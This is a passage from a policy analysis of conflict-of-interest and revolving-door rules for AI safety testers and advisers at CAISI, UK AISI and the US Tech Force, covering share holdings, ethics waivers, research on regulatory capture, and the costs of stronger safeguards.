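A researcher who leaves OpenAI for CAISI with $2 million of unsold shares has a much clearer legal problem. A 10 per cent change in the share price would raise or lower their value by $200,000, about a year's salary at the top of the main federal pay scale. The researcher could not test OpenAI's models or work on standards aimed at the few leading developers. Testing rivals' models might be barred too, since a bad result for Anthropic could send customers to OpenAI.

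That would leave little for the researcher to do, so CAISI would probably insist that they sell their shares. But employees of a private company can often sell shares only when the company arranges the sale or approves the buyer. CAISI may have to wait months for someone it wants immediately, or limit them to other work until the shares are sold.

Even if the researcher sold everything, the impartiality regulation would normally bar them for a year from matters in which OpenAI, as a recent employer, is a party. The agency can make an exception if it decides that it needs the person enough. The bar makes favouritism less likely, but it also keeps the researcher away from the models they know best until much of that knowledge is out of date.

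The rules on leaving are looser. A tester who is negotiating for a job at a developer must stay out of matters that affect the company, and under the regulations this duty can begin as soon as the tester sends it an unsolicited CV. A tester who only hopes for an offer has no such duty. After leaving, former officials may never represent a company to the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part, but they can usually take the job and advise colleagues privately.

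A stronger rule bars procurement officials involved in contract decisions above $10 million from accepting pay from the contractor for a year, according to FedScoop's *The revolving door for tech officials at Trump's DHS*. CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with developers are not purchases of that kind, so the ban would not stop a tester from joining a developer right after testing its model.

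### Civil servants and secondees at UK AISI

Staff at UK AISI are civil servants paid by the government, so the question of a fellowship's donors does not arise. The Civil Service Management Code requires them to declare any business interests or shares that they or their immediate family could benefit from through the official's position. The department can then tell them whether to keep or sell those interests and how to manage them. The code leaves more to a manager's judgement than section 208 does, and an employee who breaks the rules normally faces disciplinary action rather than prosecution.

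The Business Appointment Rules require senior civil servants to get approval for outside work for two years after they leave. More junior staff need approval only in certain circumstances, for example if they have had official dealings with the new employer or have seen its competitors' commercial secrets. A tester who has handled unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably need permission to join Anthropic, and the department could impose a waiting period or restrict what the tester works on.

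Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised on cases involving the most senior people. The government then closed it and gave its work on officials to the Civil Service Commission. Departments continued to decide cases involving less senior staff. The rules are still difficult to enforce once someone has left, because the government can no longer discipline them as an employee.

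Secondees, who are on loan to the civil service from another organisation, follow the same rules on later jobs unless they return to that organisation and stay for two years. A researcher on loan from DeepMind could therefore spend a year learning how the institute tests DeepMind's rivals, then go straight back without approval. The researcher would still have a duty of confidentiality, but would probably remember which kinds of test found something.

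By his own account, Ian Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups before he became chair, in 2023, of the taskforce that grew into UK AISI. The government said that he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) or tools to make such models safe. This agreement covered the companies whose models the taskforce was most likely to test. It dealt less fully with companies that build products on those models, which could also be affected by strict rules for their suppliers.

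Selling was a reasonable compromise, because Hogarth knew the industry partly through his investments. A ban on anyone who had ever held AI shares would have excluded him and many other people the taskforce wanted.

### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee, a category for people the government expects to employ for at most 130 days a year. Section 208 applies to these employees, but the separate ban on outside pay for government work does not. Sacks could therefore keep working at his firm, Craft Ventures.

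The White House counsel, David Warrington, gave David Sacks a waiver on 5 March 2025. It covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar*. Sacks could therefore help write rules for all cryptocurrency companies while holding interests in some of them, but the waiver did not cover a dispute or contract involving a single company. According to the White House memorandum, he and his firm had already sold more than $200 million of digital assets and related investments.

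Senators replied in a letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, that the public could not check the waiver's factual claims because Sacks's financial disclosure report was not available. Waivers generally have this weakness. The public can request a copy of a waiver, but cannot tell from the official's own summary of the holdings alone whether it leaves anything out.

Sacks also received a waiver for AI. He sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with links to AI, according to Michigan Public (2025). Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and said they lacked rigorous, objective analysis. Sacks's spokeswoman told The New York Times that he had followed the rules and that the job had cost him money.

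The figure of 400 probably overstates the conflict, because many technology companies have some connection to AI and a particular policy would affect only some of them. But waivers are easier for rich people to get, because ethics regulations allow the person granting one to compare the holding with the official's total wealth. The CAISI recruit's $2 million might be nearly everything they own, whereas the same sum would be a small share of a successful investor's assets. This comparison may be a sensible way to judge temptation, but it could mean that a young researcher has to sell while a much wealthier adviser keeps a larger stake.

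Waivers also do not excuse officials from other limits. In September 2025, seven Democrats and Senator Bernie Sanders opened an inquiry into whether Sacks had worked more than the 130 days he was allowed, according to Elizabeth Warren's Senate office (2025). The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) records that by July 2026 he had left the post and was co-chair of the president's council of science advisers.

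### The US Tech Force

The US Tech Force strains the same rules on a larger scale. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched it in December 2025 to bring technologists into federal agencies for terms of up to two years. About 500 had started work by mid-November 2026, half the goal for the first cohort, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Few are likely to work on AI safety, because the programme seems to focus more on modernising government systems than on testing frontier models, as the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* observes.

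Most recruits are early in their careers, but OPM also planned to borrow more than 100 managers from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). These managers take unpaid leave and remain employees of their companies. Many have restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that "vest", or are handed over, in instalments as long as the employee stays with the company. Someone with $600,000 of units vesting evenly over three years would receive $200,000 of shares during each year in government.

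Section 209 of the same title generally forbids outside pay for federal work. OPM's director argued in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (Kupor, 2026) that hardly anyone would join if it meant giving up these shares. In March, the Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) concluded that staff could usually keep them. It reasoned that a company was not paying for government service if it had awarded the shares earlier and would let them vest during other kinds of leave. It advised companies to make any discretionary award before they began choosing nominees, so that the award could not be a reward for joining.

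In its opinion, the Justice Department assumed, at OPM's request, that staff would stay out of every matter affecting their home company. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" during that administration. He doubted that recusal would be practical without knowing what the staff would do.

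A manager on leave from OpenAI can replace an agency's old payroll system without affecting OpenAI, but should not help the agency choose between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's, because section 208 covers an employer's interests as well as the manager's own shares. At CAISI, such a manager would be barred from much of the work for the whole posting, and selling the shares would not lift the bar while OpenAI remained the employer.

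Outsiders also need to know which companies participants come from. When the first manager was about to start, OPM had not disclosed the person's company, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. Some earlier exchanges between government and industry had stricter terms. The Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021) describes one that barred private-sector participants from nonpublic information of business value. That rule might work for a payroll project, but an AI tester could not do the job without access to developers' secrets.

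In June 2026 Kupor reported selling between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of shares in Robinhood, a trading company he had publicly promoted as a Tech Force partner. In August CREW filed a complaint asking OPM's inspector general to investigate. An OPM spokesperson had already said that the ethics review at his confirmation did not require him to sell, because the agency had no financial relationship with Robinhood. The complaint is an allegation, and its merits would depend largely on whether choosing a company as a recruitment partner could directly affect that company's share price.

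### What studies of the revolving door find

In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had worked for US senators. When a lobbyist's former boss left the Senate, the revenue the lobbyist brought in fell by 24 per cent. The senator's departure did not reduce the lobbyist's expertise, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

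The same could be true of a fellow who later becomes a lobbyist, though one year in an office probably creates weaker ties than a staff career. Senate rules bar former staff who become lobbyists from lobbying their old office for a year. The study does not show that anyone behaved differently while still working for the senator, which is what critics of fellowships most need to prove.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, compared the decisions of US patent examiners with the examiners' later jobs at law firms that file patents for clients. Examiners granted roughly 13 to 18 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. This suggests that the hope of a job, which Section 208 does not cover, can affect decisions before any negotiation begins.

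This study is the closest to AI testing, because AI testers, like patent examiners, judge the work of possible employers. Testers may have even more reason to please those employers, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. But CAISI and UK AISI cannot license a model the way an examiner can grant a patent, and their testers usually work in teams. There are also far too few model tests to repeat the analysis.

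The prospect of an industry job can also make officials stricter. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined private law firms tended to get tougher results while still in government, probably because winning hard cases shows skill that law firms will pay for. However, some lawyers based in Washington showed signs of leniency.

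An AI tester could likewise impress a developer by finding a dangerous flaw that the developer's own staff had missed. CAISI's testers have had fewer chances to build a public reputation for thoroughness since it largely stopped publishing its assessments, but a developer would still see the results for its own models and might value a demanding tester.

None of these studies covers fellows with outside funding. Unlike a patent examiner, who knows which firms could offer a job, a fellow may not know what a donor owns. The studies are better evidence for caution about later employment than for any claim about donors.

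### What would better safeguards cost?

Full disclosure, which David Skaggs has demanded, would be the reform with the fewest drawbacks. Each placement programme could publish its donors, the amounts they gave and their large holdings in AI companies, and the host office could publish the subjects each fellow works on. Some donors who value privacy would stop giving, but fellows would be just as useful. Disclosure would let an ethics officer or a reporter notice a conflict, though it would not remove it.

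Pooled funding mixes money from many donors so that no fellow depends on one of them. A programme can also hide the donors' identities from fellows, but this conflicts with full disclosure and works badly when newspapers have already named the main donor. Pooling works better if no donor provides more than, say, a fifth of the budget. Under that limit, Horizon might have to shrink until it found other donors, and all the money could still come from donors who share a belief about AI risk.

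Taken literally, Stretton's limit on the subjects fellows may work on would prevent a donor who cares about AI safety from paying for anyone to work on it, which would defeat the purpose of the fellowship. A narrower limit could bar fellows only from matters that directly affect a company in which a major donor holds a large stake. A fellow could then still explain how AI tests work but not help an agency assess that company's model. Even this might rule out much of the AI work in a small congressional office, because so few companies build frontier models.

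Cooling-off periods after government service would address the leniency that Tabakovic and Wollmann found, but they would also deter recruits, since an AI researcher who cannot join a developer may have few comparable jobs to go to. Paying people while they wait would help. At a salary of $200,000, this would cost about $100,000 per departure for a six-month ban covering only the companies whose models a tester had handled. Without that pay, the institutes would probably lose good applicants who are already taking a pay cut.

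Paying fellows with public money would end their dependence on a donor, and it is the most complete remedy for the financial conflict in fellowships. At about $150,000 each, 35 fellows, as many as in Horizon's largest cohort, would cost about $5.25 million a year. That is small for the federal government but more than half of CAISI's budget, and Congress would have to renew it every year. A public programme might also move more slowly, and its managers would still have to choose between applicants who worry most about catastrophic risk and those who worry most about discrimination.
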